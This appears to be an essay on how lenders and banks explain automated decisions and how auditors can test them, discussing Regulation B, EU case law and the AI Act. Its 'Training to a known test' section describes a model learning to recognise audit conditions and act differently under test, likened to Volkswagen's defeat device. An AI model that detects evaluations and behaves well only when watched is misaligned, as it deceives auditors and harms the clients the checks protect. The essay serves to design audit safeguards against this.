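| Factor | Applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
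| Payment history | 30 | 34 | 4 | 46 | 16 |
| Existing debts | 19 | 22 | 3 | 24 | 5 |
| Time in current job | 6 | 16 | 10 | 15 | 9 |
| Total | 55 | 72 | 17 | 85 | 30 |

Her main problem is her short time in the job under the first method and her payment history under the second. The people who barely passed also had mediocre payment histories, so that factor does little to distinguish her from them.

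Both reasons are true, but they would lead her to do different things. If she brought her job score up to the first group's average, she would have 65 points and the lender would still refuse her. If she brought her payment history up to the average of all applicants, she would have 71 and get the loan.

With only three factors, a lender could list them all. But a scorecard may have 20, and the commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, so the two methods can list different factors. The commentary also tells lenders not to leave out a principal reason, but which reasons are principal depends on the comparison group.

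The rule still removes a lot of freedom. A lender can't search for an unusual comparison group, like the one in the census example that contained only 2.1% of the data. If it also had to choose one method in advance and keep to it, it couldn't tailor the reason to each applicant, but it could still choose the method whose results less often included an awkward factor. Reporting the results of both methods would prevent this with little extra work.

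The two methods appear to remain available in 2026. The CFPB amended Regulation B on 22 April, and *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, an article by the law firm Cooley, gives 21 July as the effective date. According to the bureau's summary in *12 CFR Part 1002*, the amendments removed the test for policies that disadvantage a protected group without mentioning it, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted special lending programmes. The summary lists no change to how lenders find the reasons for a refusal. Those reasons may now matter more to applicants, because the amended regulation no longer lets them challenge a neutral policy for its effects alone.

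### Who picks the variation in European law?

European law leaves the comparison more open. In case C-203/22, the dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. But the Court did not say who should choose the variations in her data that the company describes.

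If the company chooses the comparisons, it has the same freedom as the bank that could explain a refused loan without mentioning gender. If the customer could choose, she could ask how the company would have treated a man with the same income and job. A regulator could also write a standard contrast set into the rules, such as changing each protected characteristic by itself and then each of the most heavily weighted financial factors by a fixed amount.

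Article 86 of the EU's AI Act doesn't settle the question either. It gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The organisation using the system has to provide the explanation, but the article doesn't specify a comparison for determining the main elements. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes software that assesses people's creditworthiness but not software that recommends investment funds, so the bank's client probably couldn't rely on Article 86.

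### Training to a known test

Publishing a contrast set before the audit lets the bank object to unfair comparisons, but it also lets the bank prepare for the audit. Suppose the fund assistant is a neural network, and the protocol requires the auditor to set every fund's commission to 5 points. Real menus almost never have equal commissions, so the network could learn to treat them as a sign of an audit. It could then rely on the funds' names, having learned which funds usually pay high commissions, and recommend A again, so the auditor would record no change.

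The bank could deliberately train the network to do this. It could also happen by accident if the bank kept retraining the network until it passed.

The models that Slack and others built to fool explanation programs worked in a similar way, and so did Volkswagen's diesel cars. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company's software detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

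Training to a test isn't always bad. If the bank trained its assistant to ignore commission on every possible menu, the assistant would have stopped using commission, which is the audit's goal. But the assistant might behave well only on the tested cases. An auditor can reduce this risk by making the tests resemble ordinary use. Instead of giving every fund the same commission, she could swap commissions between funds. If A and C exchanged theirs, A would score 7 points for the first client and C would score 13. The menu would still contain commissions of 5, 5, 3 and 1, so the assistant would have fewer signs that it was being tested.

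Keeping the contrast set secret would make it harder to train for, but then nobody could challenge it. A hostile auditor could fill the set with funds that had closed to new investors or with near-copies of the recommended fund, and a friendly one could leave out every fund like C. The bank's critics wouldn't find out until the audit was over, if at all.

### Sealing the set and opening it later

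A sealed commitment lets an auditor keep a contrast set secret and later prove that she hasn't changed it. It uses a hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. If *S* is the contrast set and *r* is a long random number, the auditor publishes

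*c* = *H*(*S*, *r*)

where *H* is the hash function. The random number prevents guessing. A menu of 40 funds has only 780 pairs, so if the secret were a single pair, the bank could hash all 780 and see which one matched. It can't do this without knowing *r*.

The audit would then run as follows:

1. The auditor publishes *c*.
2. The bank freezes its model and publishes a hash of the model file, again with a random number added.
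3. The auditor reveals *S* and *r*, and anyone can check that they produce *c*.
4. The auditor runs the tests on the frozen model.

The bank can't train the frozen model to fit a contrast set it hasn't seen, and the auditor can't change the set after seeing how the model behaves. But the auditor could still seal ten different sets and open only the one that gave the result she wanted. To prevent this, a public register would have to allow only one sealed set per audit or require her to open them all.

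The bank also has no chance to object before step 3. If it can object afterwards, it can run the tests privately and then challenge only the comparisons that make it look bad. It would help if the auditor published the rules for choosing foils and replacement values early, so that the bank and its critics could argue about them, and sealed only the particular clients and menus. Once she opens the list, the bank can use it to prepare for the next audit, so each audit needs new cases.

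### Drawing cases after the model is frozen

If the rules are public, nobody has to write a secret list. The auditor can draw the cases at random after the bank has frozen its model. Until then, she doesn't know which cases will come up either, so she can't leak them or choose them to suit her own views.

The bank and the auditor can produce the random seed together, much as the provider and customer do in Yadav's system. Each publishes a sealed commitment to a number, then both reveal their numbers and add them. Because each commits before seeing the other's number, neither can control the total. One side might refuse to reveal its number after seeing that the result would be unfavorable, so the protocol should treat a refusal by the bank as a failed audit and a refusal by the auditor as a withdrawn accusation.

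It is usually better to draw the clients at random, so that neither side can choose them, and to pick the foils by a rule. Suppose commission changed the recommendation for 30 of the 3,000 clients in the sample, and each of those clients had 39 alternative funds, only one of which would reveal the change. If the auditor drew one random foil per client, she would have about a 46% chance of missing all 30 cases. If she instead followed the protocol and used the alternative that ranks highest when commission is neutralised, she would find all 30.

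Even a well-designed sample provides little information about any one client outside it. A bank could pass with 20 changed recommendations out of 3,000, and a client outside the sample could still have received a worse fund because of commission. She would need a test of her own case. The result also applies only to the frozen model, so the bank would need another audit after any update that could affect its recommendations.

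### Proving that the bank followed the procedure

Publishing a hash of the model file doesn't prove that the bank uses that file. The bank could freeze one model for the audit and use another for clients. Cryptographic proofs like those of Yadav and colleagues can help because they tie each decision and its explanation to the committed model.

A bank using the fund assistant could commit to its model and its menu, then attach a proof to each explanation. The proof might show that the committed model recommended A, and that the foil in the explanation was the highest-ranked alternative once commission was neutralised. The client could check the proof without seeing the bank's scores. For the first client, the bank would then have to name C as the foil, because no other fund on the menu would satisfy the rule.

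No such system seems to exist for foils. It would be harder to build for a large language model than for a simple scoring rule, because a language model needs more computation and commission is harder to switch off in it. The proof would also depend on whoever defined commission to include all of it. A bank that had renamed part of its commission "partner quality" could correctly prove that it had neutralised the rest.

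The menu raises a similar difficulty. A bank that removed C before committing to the menu could still produce a valid proof for the remaining three funds. To catch this, the auditor would have to compare the bank's menu for that day with an independent list of the funds the client was eligible to buy, perhaps from the regulator or the fund companies.
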